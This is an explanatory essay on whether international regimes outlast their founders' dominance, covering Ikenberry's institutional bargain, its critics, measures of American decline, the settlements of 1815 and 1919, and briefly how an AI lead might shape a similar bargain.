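# Institutional bargains and whether international regimes outlast the dominance of their founders

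## What would it mean for a regime to outlast its founder's dominance?

An institutional bargain is an exchange in which a leading state accepts limits on how it uses its power, and weaker states accept the order it proposes. The United States struck several such bargains in the 1940s, when it led the founding of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the military alliance NATO. These bargains attract a leading state partly because rules written at the height of its power might still serve it when it is weaker. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1970s over whether that hope is reasonable. Some hold that rules last only as long as the power behind them, while others hold that rules become able to last without it. The argument is hard to settle partly because "the rules survived" and "American dominance ended" can each mean several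 different things.

### Regimes, orders and hegemons

The standard definition of a regime comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who wrote in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) that a regime consists of the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right. Norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions, and procedures are how members make decisions together. In trade after 1945, the principle was that open markets make countries richer, and the norm was that a country should treat all its trading partners alike. The rules capped tariffs on particular goods, and the procedures were rounds of negotiation. A regime is therefore what states have agreed to expect of one another on some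 subject, whether or not it has a headquarters and staff.

Krasner adds that a regime must be more than a temporary arrangement that changes with every shift in power or interest. During the Korean War, both sides left certain sanctuaries unbombed out of short-term calculation, and Krasner follows the political scientist Robert Jervis in denying that this was a regime. This requirement makes it harder to test whether regimes outlast their founders' power, because an arrangement that collapsed with its founder could be excluded as never having been a regime. It is safer to require only that states have agreed on rules, norms and procedures, and to use evidence to determine whether the regime lasted. Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, lean the same way. They point out that some scholars had written of an "oil regime" between 1945 and 1970, when American interests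 and power were enough to explain what governments did.

An international order is the wider pattern of relations among states, which many regimes together help to maintain. States can follow a regime's rules even as the wider order becomes unstable. Haggard and Simmons note that governments in the late 1960s kept their commitments to fixed exchange rates, which caused chaos in the currency markets.

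A hegemon is a state strong enough and willing to make and uphold the main rules of an order. Keohane (2016), in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, describes the position as "the ability to make and enforce the rules". The definition here adds willingness because the United States had a hegemon's resources well before it acted as one. The economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth of the 1930s Depression on "British inability and United States unwillingness" to stabilise the world economy, and Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, places that phrase at the origin of the debate.

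Decline, too, has two senses. Absolute decline means a state produces less than it did, or can do less. Relative decline means its share of the world's wealth or power falls, which can happen even while its economy grows every year. Suppose a country produces half of the world's output and grows at 2 per cent a year while the world grows at 4 per cent. After 25 years its output is 64 per cent larger, but its share has dropped from 50 per cent to 31 per cent. Nearly all the literature on American decline concerns relative decline.

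### Three ways for dominance to end

A founder is the state, or small group of states, that used its power and money to set up a regime. Most theories are about a founder that other states overtake or catch up with. The American share of world production, for example, was bound to fall as Western Europe and Japan rebuilt after 1945. A founder in this position may still want the regime, but it can no longer bear the costs or punish cheating by itself.

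A founder that still has the means to lead can also choose to leave a regime, obstruct it or stop paying for it. The American Senate did something close to this after the First World War, when it kept the United States out of the League of Nations that President Woodrow Wilson had championed.

Or the other members may openly stop complying, even though the founder is as rich and well armed as before. Secret cheating is different because it leaves the norm intact. Spies who pose as diplomats, for example, abuse the rules that protect envoys without openly challenging them. Krasner observes that Iran challenged the norm itself when groups with its government's approval seized American diplomats in 1979.

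Real cases mix the three kinds of ending. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, partly under pressure from its deficits and partly by its own choice. The distinction still matters because each kind of ending strains a regime differently. A regime that makes room for rising members may have no defence against a founder that leaves and withdraws its funding.

### Four degrees of survival

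Survival also comes in degrees, and a claim that a regime has survived should specify which of these it means:

1. The organisation still exists.
2. Its rules are still in force.
3. States still obey them.
4. The rules still serve their purpose.

Norland, a hypothetical country, owns 60 per cent of the fishing boats on a shared sea. It persuades five neighbours to join a Herring Commission, which sets catch limits for all six countries so that enough herring are left to breed. Norland's patrol ships do most of the policing. Forty years later, Norland owns 20 per cent of the boats and has scrapped most of the patrols. If the commission still meets and pays its staff, the organisation exists, though that may not mean much. If the members have never repealed the catch limits, the rules are still in force, even if every skipper ignores them. If the boats keep within the limits, the states are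 obeying the rules. If herring are still plentiful, the rules may be serving their purpose. But the herring might vanish even if every boat kept within the limits, because the commission had worked them out for a colder sea.

Obedience is the hardest of the four to judge, because a state that keeps a rule may have had no wish to break it. Haggard and Simmons therefore measure a regime's strength by how well members comply when its rules conflict with their short-term interests. In the example, this means looking at compliance in years when herring prices are high and no patrol is in sight.

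Whether the rules are "still in force" can be equally contentious, because most long-lived regimes amend them. Krasner treats new rules and procedures as change within a regime, and new norms and principles as a change of regime. By this test, the Herring Commission's regime would continue if it lowered its limits, but a new regime would replace it if the Commission gave up conservation and started selling licences to the highest bidder, even if the Commission itself survived. Members may disagree about which kind of change has happened. When the trade rules of the 1970s let poor countries have special preferences, rich countries called this a temporary exception, while spokesmen for the poor countries saw the start of a new norm, with redistribution replacing equal treatment.

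The more vaguely an analyst states a regime's norms, the longer the regime appears to last. The political scientist John Ruggie described the postwar trade norm as "embedded liberalism", meaning open markets with room for governments to protect their own societies from the resulting shocks. Haggard and Simmons object that it is hard to imagine a state abandoning so broad a norm, so an analyst who adopts it will nearly always report stability. Analysts can avoid this problem by taking the regime's purpose from what the founders wrote down at the start.

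### How far has the American share fallen?

The usual measure of dominance is a state's share of world gross domestic product (GDP). Estimates for the United States disagree most about the starting point. *American Economic Power Hasn't Declined—It Globalized!* (Starrs, 2013) gives the usual figures for the years just after 1945 as 40 per cent to "half". Cohen gives a third for 1950 and less than a quarter 25 years later. Reinhart (2017) has the share falling from nearly 30 per cent at the end of the war to about 18 per cent. GZERO Media (2017) cites World Bank figures of 36.4 per cent in 1970 and 24.6 per cent in 2016.

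Much of the spread in modern figures comes from how statisticians convert other currencies into dollars. They can use market exchange rates or purchasing power parity, which values a haircut or a washing machine at the same price everywhere. Purchasing power parity raises the measured GDP of poorer countries, where many things are cheap. World Bank data in DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* put American GDP in 2025 at $30.8 trillion and Chinese GDP, at purchasing power, at $41.2 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output that year at $118.2 trillion by market rates and $210.3 trillion by purchasing power. The American share is therefore about 26 per cent by market rates and 15 per cent by purchasing power.

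| Estimate of the US share of world output | 1945–50 | 1970–75 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common postwar estimates (Starrs) | 40–50% | – | – |
| Cohen | about 33% | under 25% | – |
| Market exchange rates (GZERO Media; DCReport with IMF) | – | 36% | 26% (2025) |
| Reinhart | nearly 30% | – | 18% (2017) |
| Purchasing power (DCReport with IMF) | – | – | 15% (2025) |

Figures from different rows cannot safely be compared. Setting "half" in 1945 against 15 per cent now exaggerates the fall because the two figures come from different methods. Market rates are often the better guide here. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, argue that market rates capture what an economy can bring to bear on foreigners, while purchasing power is a better measure of what a state can mobilise at home.

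Other measures of dominance have moved differently. Chase-Dunn and Zhai present one index of the ships and aircraft that can project force across oceans. The United States had more than 90 per cent of the world total during the Korean War, about half in the 1980s, 68 per cent in the early 2000s and 58 per cent in 2018. The gap between the leader and the next country also matters. Starrs gives the hypothetical example of a leader whose share falls from 40 to 30 per cent while the next country's falls from 20 to 10. The leader has lost a quarter of its share but has gone from twice the size of its nearest rival to three times. He concludes that any threshold for "dominance" is somewhat arbitrary.

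### Did American dominance end at all?

By the early 1980s most American specialists assumed that their country's hegemony was over or nearly over. Two well-known scholars disputed this for different reasons.

In *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?*, the political scientist Bruce Russett (1985) thought that his colleagues were wrong to measure a state's power base, the resources it holds, instead of its control over outcomes, whether events go as it wishes. The American power base had shrunk relative to others, but he argued that American control over outcomes had not shrunk much, especially if one counted security along with economics. He explained this partly by arguing that many of the benefits of what the United States supplied had gone to the United States in particular, so these were not public goods from which everyone gained equally. Those benefits,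 above all the spread of American culture, helped it keep control.

Susan Strange, a British political economist, went further. *The Persistent myth of lost hegemony* (Strange, 1987) identified four structures within which states and firms have to operate (security, production, finance and knowledge) and concluded that the United States dominated all four. She called this kind of influence structural power. In a passage that Gwynn reproduces in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, she defined it as the power "to decide how things shall be done", rather than to make a particular country do a particular thing. Finance is the clearest example, because a state that shapes the world's credit system can acquire purchasing power without producing or trading for it, as the blog post *Can you guess the source?* (2011) paraphrases the point.

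Strange's statistics were weaker than her idea. Milner and Snyder (1988), in *Lost Hegemony?*, showed that she had misread a crucial table. The table divided the American economy by industry, so its main headings added to 100 per cent, but she took it to give the American share of world output in each industry. Because the figures were steady from 1970 to 1985, she used them as her evidence against decline. The correct data showed the United States losing ground in world output, in exports and in several high-technology industries. Milner and Snyder did not claim to have refuted her, however. Her preferred measure also counted the production of American firms abroad, and she had offered no figures for that. Strange (1988), in a reply also titled *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony*, said that the right evidence would be too difficult to collect.

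Starrs later collected something close to it. Among the world's 2,000 largest corporations in 2012, American companies took the largest share of profits in 18 of 25 sectors. American investors owned 46 per cent of the shares of the top 500, although the United States produced only 22 per cent of world output. China exported nearly all iPhones, but the Taiwanese company that assembled them there earned $2.6 billion in profit in 2011, compared with Apple's $33 billion. These numbers support Strange on ownership, but they stop in 2012 and do not establish that Washington can direct what the firms do, an assumption that Milner and Snyder had already called questionable.

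Several declinists eventually changed their minds. Cohen, himself a former declinist, recounts that Krasner conceded in 1989 that the American position had stabilised, and that Keohane wrote of Strange in 2000, "I should have listened to her earlier". On this account, the extraordinary American share of 1945 was an accident of war, and most of its later fall was due to other countries' recovery. Reich and Lebow (2017) make the opposite objection in *Influence and Hegemony*, arguing that American hegemony, so far as it ever existed, was a brief postwar episode.

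The dispute matters here because a regime can outlast its founder's dominance only if that dominance has ended. If Reich and Lebow are right, the trade and money rules still working in 1990 had by then run for decades without a hegemon, which would be strong evidence that regimes can last without one. If Strange is right, the hegemon was there all along, and the survival of those rules doesn't show that regimes can do without it.

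Russett's distinction raises a further difficulty, because someone who judges dominance by outcomes will count a healthy American-made regime as a sign that America still dominates. By that standard, no regime could ever outlast its founder's dominance. To avoid this circularity, one has to measure the founder's resources separately from the regime's performance, area by area. China's economy is now about a third larger than America's at purchasing power parity, so America's relative decline in economic size is no longer in serious doubt. Its decline in finance is much less clear, since the dollar "retains its dominant position" as the world's reserve currency.

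### Why the question now arises for AI

An AI lead is the time or capability by which one state or coalition is ahead of others in the most advanced artificial intelligence. A state with such a lead could use it much as the United States used its industrial lead in the 1940s. It could offer others something they cannot yet make for themselves in return for security rules, such as inspections or limits on dangerous uses, that bind everyone, including itself. But it might have far less time to do this. The American share of world output has been falling for some eighty years and is still about a quarter at market rates, whereas an AI lead could be gone in a few years or even months. The founding state would have to negotiate the rules and get them working before then, with partners who knew when they signed that its lead was temporary.

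## Why would the strongest state agree to bind itself?

A state at the height of its power can win most disputes without rules, and any rule it agrees to may later stop it from doing something it wants to do. The best-known explanation of why it might bind itself anyway comes from the American political scientist John Ikenberry. In *After Victory* (2000), he compared what the winners of great wars did with their new power. He argued that from 1815 onwards, and most of all after 1945, they used it to found institutions that limited themselves as well as others. He called this "strategic restraint".

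### The winner's offer

A great war destroys the old rules and leaves one state, or a few, with what Ikenberry calls a "windfall" of power. The winner can dominate, using its strength to prevail in later disputes over who gets what. It can also abandon the others and go home, or try to transform its advantage into a lasting order that other states accept.

Domination benefits the strongest state at first, but that state has to keep winning the same disputes, probably with a shrinking advantage. Ikenberry describes the leading state as "sitting on a declining power base", in a passage that the political scientist Henry Nau quotes in Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange of letters about Ikenberry's book. This decline makes it appealing for the state to write rules while it is still strong.

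Weaker states have to agree to this bargain, and they fear that the winner will either dominate or abandon them. Closer ties can make both dangers worse, because a country that hosts foreign troops and relies on a foreign market is easier to bully and in more trouble if its protector leaves. If weaker states expect the leader to decline, they might also do better to refuse now and get better terms later, a possibility Ikenberry himself raises.

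The institutional bargain is meant to overcome these doubts. The leader gives up some of what it could extract now in return for an order that should continue to suit it. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which a party can accept losing an election because the winners cannot use their time in office to shut it out for good. He argues that international institutions can do something similar if they "limit the returns to power", so that a state cannot make a temporary advantage permanent.

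*Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005) divides the American version of the institutional bargain into two exchanges. In the realist bargain, the United States gave its allies protection and access to its markets, and they gave it diplomatic, economic and logistical support. In the liberal bargain, they accepted American leadership, and the United States agreed to follow common rules and consult them. Only the liberal bargain involves self-binding, because a state could trade protection for support without limiting itself.

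### Making the promise believable

A strong state can promise restraint and then change its mind, so its promise means little unless something makes it hard to break. Ikenberry thinks institutions can do this. Fixed procedures make the state's conduct easier to predict. They also give its partners what he calls "voice opportunities", chances to influence a decision before the state makes it. For example, an ally with a seat on a council can object to a plan while it is still a draft.

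Some institutions let members block decisions. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* presents veto rights as a concession that powerful states write into founding treaties to win weaker states' support. Powerful states would rather keep control, but an organisation tends to be less effective and less legitimate when weaker states have not joined willingly.

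Leaving also has to be hard. Ikenberry writes of commitments that are "difficult to retract", though the difficulty is often not legal. The IMF lets any member withdraw, and Poland, Cuba and Indonesia all did so between 1950 and 1965. The larger obstacles are what a state would lose by leaving and what it would have to rebuild elsewhere.

Ikenberry expects such bargains under two conditions. The first is that the states involved are democracies. Their politics are open, so foreigners can see policy changes coming and lobby against them, and he thinks this makes the institutions that link democracies "stickier". The second is a large gap in power. A dominant state can more easily give up short-term gains for long-term ones, and weaker states want its commitments more because they have more to fear from it. He uses both conditions to explain why the settlement of 1945 went further than those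 of 1815 and 1919.

### A two-period example

An invented example makes the logic easier to check. A leader and a partner divide a sum in each of two periods, now and later. If they cooperate, the sum is 100. If the leader relies on coercion, quarrelling wastes a fifth of it, leaving 80. The leader can take 80 per cent of that now, or 64, but later it will be weaker and able to take only 40 per cent, or 32. Alternatively, the two can sign a deal that gives the leader 52 and the partner 48 in each period.

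| | Leader now | Partner now | Leader later | Partner later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 64 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Fixed 52/48 split | 52 | 48 | 52 | 48 |

If the leader signs, it gives up 12 now and gains 20 later. Let *d* be the value it places on a unit received later, compared with a unit received now. It should sign if 20*d* is at least 12, which means *d* is at least 0.6. A government that expects to lose office soon might have a lower *d*. A government that doesn't believe its country will decline might also refuse, because if it expected to take 64 in the later period too, it would expect to lose 12 in both periods by signing.

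The partner gains at once, going from 16 to 48, so it does not wait for better terms. In the later period, the deal gives it 48, but it could get the same by scrapping the deal and taking 60 per cent of 80, which makes it indifferent between staying and leaving. If the leader declined slightly more than expected and could take only 35 per cent by coercion, the partner could get 52 outside the deal and would leave.

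Exit costs change this. Suppose that the partner loses 10 by scrapping the deal. Leaving is then worth only 38 to the partner, so the leader can hold out for 62 in the later period. If the leader instead keeps to the agreed 52, the deal can survive a much steeper decline, because the partner would stay until the leader's share under coercion fell below 27.5 per cent. A partner that foresaw this would normally still sign, since it gains 32 now and risks losing 10 later.

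The example fits less well with Ikenberry's claim about large gaps in power. If the leader could take 90 per cent by coercion now, it would get 72 after the losses coercion causes. Signing would leave it 20 worse off now, the same amount it stands to gain later, so it would sign only if it cared about the future at least as much as the present. A bigger lead makes restraint more valuable to the partner, but the leader also gives up more by accepting it. The claim holds only if very dominant states are unusually patient, or if they lose more through coercion than the leader does in this example.

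### Can an institution hold a hegemon?

The best-known critic of the argument is the political scientist Randall Schweller. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), he called Ikenberry's book a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that institutions can limit a hegemon's power. He argued that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states", because a strong state that controls an institution can use it to bind only weaker members, while an institution independent of the strong state has no means of making that state obey.

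Schweller supported this with cases in which Washington overrode its allies. The Eisenhower administration refused to back Britain and France in the Suez crisis of 1956. The Kennedy administration adopted a new nuclear strategy that allies opposed, and the Nixon administration opened relations with China without consulting Japan. Glaser (2019), in *A Flawed Framework*, considers these cases important but points out that they do not bear on Ikenberry's central argument. Weaker states wanted protection from the hegemon itself, and the United States did not use force against an ally in any of these cases.

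Glaser's own objection is that a state may break an agreement when the stakes are high. Doing so damages its reputation and weakens norms that it may want others to keep. This harm can deter it in ordinary disputes but may look small when a major war is in prospect. The harm also falls mostly in the future, which governments tend to discount. In the example above, suppose a crisis lets the leader seize 75 of the 80 now. Keeping the deal would then mean giving up 23 now to gain 20 later, so the leader would break it even without discounting the future. Weak states most need the promise to hold in these situations.

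He also looks for a case where binding would have solved a problem if governments had trusted it. After 1945, Britain and France feared that West Germany would recover and rearm. They could have tied it into a purely European institution, as some American officials wanted, but they insisted on an American military presence because they did not believe an institution would be enough to restrain Germany. This is good evidence of what the two governments believed, but it is not a perfect test, because Ikenberry claims that binding works best among democracies, and West Germany's democracy was still new and unproven.

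Schweller offers another explanation, that America's allies stayed after the Cold War because they had no reason to fear the United States, which had little history of conquest and shared their values. On this view, the institutions lasted because relations were already good. Security ties in East Asia lend this some support. Ikenberry notes that American alliances there are mostly bilateral, with far less multilateral rule-making than in Europe. Yet the alliance with Japan also outlived the Cold War. If looser ties held as well as tight ones, binding may have mattered less than Ikenberry supposed.

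Jervis offered a partial defence in the 2002 exchange. He agreed that an institution cannot stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules, but he thought institutions may already have shaped what those leaders want and which tools they have. Germany, for example, has no nuclear weapons partly because NATO had already met many of its needs for security and status. An institution that could not stop a war during a crisis might still have kept the crisis from arising. But Jervis conceded that the United States is powerful and insulated enough to resist much of this influence, so he found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

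In reply, Schweller complained that Jervis's argument was very hard to disprove, because however often states broke the rules, Jervis could say that they would have broken them more often without the institution. Schweller therefore proposed a test. If institutions change what states want, members should break the rules less often over time, even while the hegemon declines. If they break them more often as it declines, they had probably complied mostly because of the hegemon's power. The test is fair in principle, but it needs a period in which everyone agrees that the hegemon is declining, and scholars have disputed whether American hegemony declined at all.

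Nau questioned whether binding institutions cause the stable order. By Ikenberry's own account, they appear where the gap in power is large and the states are democracies, so those two conditions might explain both the institutions and the order. Nau argued that democracies have similar standards for the legitimate use of force and so feel less threatened by one another's armies in the first place. Schweller did not accept this either. He pointed out that the United States had been a democracy both when it was isolationist and when it was not, so its democratic character does little to predict how it will define its interests.

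### Joining for want of a better option

Ikenberry's bargain depends on consent, which seems to imply that weaker states gain from it. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) challenges that inference, arguing that states can join an institution voluntarily and still be worse off than they were before it existed. Most scholars had assumed that states create an institution only if it leaves at least some of them better off and none worse off.

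Weaker states join because of what Gruber calls "go-it-alone power". Suppose a small country earns 50 from trade. Two large neighbours then form a trading club, business moves inside it, and the small country's earnings fall to 30. If joining would raise them to 40, it should apply. Nobody has threatened it, and it prefers joining to staying out, but it would have preferred that the club had never existed. The founders removed that option by going ahead. Gruber applies this to Mexico's decision to seek a free-trade agreement with the United States after the Americans and Canadians had signed one in 1988.

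This kind of power differs from coercion, and it leaves little evidence because the records would show only a willing applicant. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, credited Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions but disagreed with him about why institutions have grown stronger and more numerous.

Glaser makes a similar point about alliances. A dominant state can get very unequal terms without threatening force, simply by threatening not to sign. The weaker state may call the resulting agreement legitimate, or it may only have recognised that it could get nothing better. In the two-period example, suppose that the weaker state would get 48 now if the leader kept its promise, 5 if the leader betrayed it, and 16 if it never signed. Looking only at the present period, it should sign unless it puts the chance of betrayal above about 74 per cent. Weaker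 states' willingness to join is therefore poor evidence that they believed the leader's promise.

Gruber's account fits trade agreements among healthy economies more easily than it fits the institutions founded around 1945. His mechanism works by making a state's existing position worse, and most European governments in 1945 had no comfortable position to lose. Ikenberry describes them as particularly eager for American commitments. Which account is right matters for an institution's survival, because a founder in decline also loses some of its ability to go ahead alone. Members that joined only because they had no alternative may then get one, and they would have little loyalty to keep them in.

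### Is restraint only prudence?

Another objection, from Glaser, is that leading states do restrain themselves but no special theory is needed to explain it. Ikenberry wrote against a simple version of realism, the school that explains international politics mainly by the distribution of power. In that version, strong states expand when they can and others combine against them. Glaser replies that realism has developed beyond this version. Defensive realists argue that a state can often make itself safer by cooperating and holding back, since an aggressive policy frightens others into arming. On this view, a strong state can restrain itself out of prudence, without an institution to make it do so.

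American officials seem to have thought in these terms. *The Predatory Hegemon* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) notes that, after the Cold War, leaders of both parties believed a liberal order would be good for the United States as well as for the world. But Ikenberry writes that the United States tried to lock others in while leaving itself as free as it could. In *A World of Our Making* (*Democracy Journal*), he writes that its shift from wanting a friendly world to running an international order was "not entirely deliberate".

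A merely prudent state will drop its restraint as soon as its calculations change, while a bound state should keep some of it for a while because it would lose too much by leaving. The two-period example combines prudence and binding. The leader signs out of self-interest, but the losses it would suffer by leaving then keep the deal going after self-interest alone would have ended it. Any test of the theory has to look at times when the leader wanted to do something the rules forbade and had the strength to do it.

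Many saw the invasion of Iraq in 2003 as such a time. Writing two years later, Ikenberry accepted that the order had become more fragile. With the Soviet Union gone, the United States could act alone more easily, and its allies needed it less and trusted its power less. He also acknowledged that the United States might be tempted to replace common rules with a "hub and spoke" system of separate deals with client states. But he predicted that it would return to rules, because such an empire would cost too much and rest on an inflated idea of American power, and because it would want strong institutions in place before China and India caught up.

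According to that reply, the United States would return to restraint because restraint was in its interest, which is very close to what Glaser means by prudence. This weakens the original claim, because the institutions need not have stopped Washington from doing anything it was determined to do.

### Ikenberry's later reassessment

In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry reassessed his book's arguments in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. By then he had conceded that his early statements about why the order stayed so stable after 1989 were too strong.

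Ikenberry went further in an interview with the student journalist Keith Maben on 6 February 2026, published as *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*. He said that the order had become more likely to collapse and that the administration was deliberately trying to take it apart. He still expected most of the institutions to survive, since they are "very hard to kill" and countries such as Canada, Japan and Australia have their own reasons to keep them going. But he treated whether anyone would believe an American promise again as a separate question. Foreign governments had now seen voters return a president who rejected the bargain, and knew it could happen again.

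His theory relies partly on democracy, and in 2000 he expected open, democratic politics to make American commitments harder to reverse. In 2026 he described an "executive order presidency", in which one person can damage the international order without Congress having a say. He also accepted that polarised societies find it harder to make lasting commitments. A president who favours America's old role may hold office for only four or eight years before the other party reverses it. Evidently, democracy by itself does not make commitments last. The main parties must also agree on the commitment, or domestic law must make it hard for one of them to undo it alone.

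Allies are also less inclined to say that the old bargain bound everybody. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the idea of a rules-based order had always been "partially false", because the strongest states would "exempt themselves when convenient". *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026), which quotes the speech, notes that he also credited American hegemony with providing public goods such as open sea lanes. His description is closer to Schweller's view than to Ikenberry's, because in it the hegemon provides real benefits but the rules bind it only loosely. In 2026 Ikenberry proposed that Congress take back its authority over tariffs and security, so that a future president would have less power to break American commitments.

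## Do the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 bear the argument out?

Ikenberry developed his theory from the settlements that followed the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. In his account, the leading state made more ambitious plans each time to bind itself and others. We can compare the settlements fairly by asking how dominant the leader was, what it offered to give up, what others accepted, and how long the result lasted.

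### 1815: a settlement with two leaders

Britain paid for much of the final campaign against Napoleon. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, it promised Austria, Prussia and Russia £5 million for the year, and each of the four agreed to keep 150,000 men in the field. They also pledged to stay allied for at least 20 years, which Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, calls an unprecedented length. Their Quadruple Alliance of November 1815 renewed the pledge and added regular meetings, which France joined in 1818. The great powers' practice of settling disputes together in conference became known as the Concert of Europe.

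Ikenberry treats Britain as the leading state of 1815, but it led in finance and at sea, not on land. Slantchev (2005), *Territory and Commitment*, puts the armies of 1816 at 800,000 men for Russia, 255,000 for Britain, 220,000 for Austria and about 130,000 each for France and Prussia. These figures leave out British sea power and overstate how ready Russia's troops were. Still, when Tsar Alexander I claimed most of Poland at the Congress of Vienna, Britain and Austria objected and then gave way, because his army already occupied the territory.

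Historians disagree about what to call this distribution of power. Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, describes a "dual hegemony", British in western Europe and Russian in the east. Gruner (1992) sees a reformed balance among several powers. A 2025 book by the historian Andrew Lambert, reviewed in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, argues that Britain managed Europe from offshore, notably by securing the Scheldt estuary against a French invasion. In all three accounts, Britain could protect itself and influence the continent but could not make and uphold the continent's rules alone.

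Britain's offer was also limited. It accepted a long alliance and a duty to consult, and it was willing to bargain away some captured colonies. But Slantchev notes that the foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, kept maritime rights off the agenda and refused to give up colonies with naval bases. Britain therefore did not restrict the sea power on which its lead depended. In 1818 it also rejected Alexander's proposal that the powers guarantee one another's borders and governments.

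Ikenberry argues that the states failed to agree on a general guarantee mainly because they were undemocratic and so could not make binding commitments. Yet Britain, the power with the strongest parliament, was among the most reluctant. The historian J. M. Roberts (2001), in *Pushing Restraint*, writes that European statesmen often complained that British governments could not commit their successors.

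The great powers accepted the 1815 settlement because each got something it valued. Smaller states had little choice. When the powers took about half of the king of Saxony's territory, their envoys told him they had come for his consent, not his opinion.

The regular congresses, the closest thing the Concert had to an organisation, ended in 1822 after Britain objected to using the alliance to suppress revolutions. States obeyed the Concert's main territorial rules for much longer, about four decades in all. No two great powers went to war with each other until 1854, and they still met when a crisis required it. When a revolt in Belgium in 1830 broke up the Dutch kingdom that the powers had enlarged as a barrier against France, a conference in London agreed to replace it with an independent and neutral Belgium. *From Balance to Concert* (Jervis, 1985) dates the Concert from 1815 to 1854, but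 its strongest form only to 1822.

### Changed habits or a well-drawn map?

Schroeder credits the long peace to a change in how governments thought. They had learned from the Napoleonic Wars that expansion could not make them secure, so they accepted limits on how they competed, a change he compares to giving up high-stakes poker for contract bridge. When one power threatened to break a treaty, the others usually drew it into a conference and jointly pressed it to respect the rules, which he calls "grouping". Earlier governments might have formed a hostile alliance instead.

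Slantchev thinks governments wanted much the same things as before, but the map had changed. The Vienna settlement gave Britain and Russia what they most wanted. It also surrounded France with stronger neighbours and divided the continent into spheres of influence, so that almost any seizure of land would harm a state with the means to resist. The settlement was self-enforcing because the states strong enough to upset it had no wish to, and any others that wanted to try expected to be stopped.

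Slantchev supports this by comparing the Concert with the Peace of Utrecht, which ended an earlier French bid for mastery of Europe in 1713. The victors then also readmitted France quickly, formed a Quadruple Alliance and tried to manage Europe through conferences. But the great powers fought one another 20 times between 1715 and 1814, compared with once during the Concert. The contrast is large even allowing for the Concert's shorter span. If similar institutions existed in both periods, they cannot by themselves explain the peace after 1815. He points instead to the eighteenth century's indecisive wars, scattered territories and many weak small states, which made every settlement look temporary.

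Two crises over the duchy of Schleswig provide a second comparison. In 1848 Prussia supported a revolt there against Denmark. Russia, backed by Britain and France, warned Prussia off, and Prussia sought an armistice. By 1864 Russia had lost the Crimean War to Britain and France, resented the peace terms and no longer wished to defend the settlement. When almost the same dispute arose that year, Prussia no longer faced the threat that had restrained it, and it joined Austria in driving the Danes out.

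Slantchev's account explains Russian conduct towards the Ottoman Empire, which the Vienna settlement did not cover, less well. He says himself that the other powers could do little there except plead with the tsar. Yet when Russia defeated the Ottomans in 1829, it left the sultan on his throne. Rendall (2006), in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, counts this as self-restraint, though he agrees that the balance of power also restrained Russia, Prussia and France. Russia may still have acted out of prudence, since the tsar's advisers had concluded that a weak neighbour suited Russia better than a partition would.

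Lascurettes quotes the political scientist Jennifer Mitzen, who argues that the founders added a duty to consult because they doubted that redrawn borders alone could keep the peace. This shows what they thought they needed, but it may not show what worked.

Slantchev's two comparisons seem the best evidence on either side, and they leave a modest role for self-binding. Conferences helped governments find terms, but they worked best when states able to enforce the terms also wanted to. The settlement survived Britain's withdrawal from the congresses in 1822 because Russia was still willing to defend it. It broke down once Russia withdrew after 1856, and wars in 1859, 1866 and 1870–71 redrew the map of Italy and Germany.

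A slower change, in the value of territory, might have undone the Vienna settlement anyway. Prussia had wanted Saxony but received land on the Rhine as compensation. Nobody foresaw that the coal there would help make Prussia an industrial power. The settlement matched territory to strength in 1815 but had no means of adjusting when some of that territory became far more valuable.

### 1919: a bargain that the leader refused

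By 1919 the United States had the world's largest economy, and its wartime allies owed it a great deal of money. But Roberts points out that demobilisation dissolved American military power almost overnight, when talks on the peace treaties had hardly begun.

President Woodrow Wilson proposed to commit the United States through the League of Nations. Article X of the League's Covenant required members to respect and preserve one another's territory and independence against external aggression. If an attack came, the League's Council would advise members on how to meet this obligation. The Council generally needed unanimity, so the United States could have blocked advice it disliked, but it would still have accepted a general duty to act.

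Other governments were willing to make concessions for an American commitment. France had wanted to separate the Rhineland from Germany for its own security, but it dropped this demand in return for a temporary occupation and separate treaties in which the United States and Britain promised to help it against a German attack. This closely resembles Ikenberry's bargain, because a weaker ally moderated its demands in exchange for a promise from stronger ones.

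The promise failed in the American Senate, which had to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who led the opposition, offered to accept the League with reservations. The most important was that the United States would have no obligation under Article X unless Congress agreed to act in each case. Wilson told his supporters to reject the offer. In November 1919 the treaty failed both with the reservations and without them. In March 1920 a version with reservations received 49 votes to 35, seven short of two-thirds, and many Democrats loyal to Wilson voted against it. The Senate never voted on the separate guarantee to France. Britain's guarantee depended on the American one, so it lapsed too.

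Ikenberry concludes that a bargain was "within reach" and that it failed largely for reasons particular to the moment, including Wilson's stubbornness and the poor use of American power. The vote supports him on membership, since seven senators could have brought the United States into the League. But the version they would have approved removed the automatic obligation from Article X, so the Senate was much further from accepting Wilson's form of self-binding than from joining.

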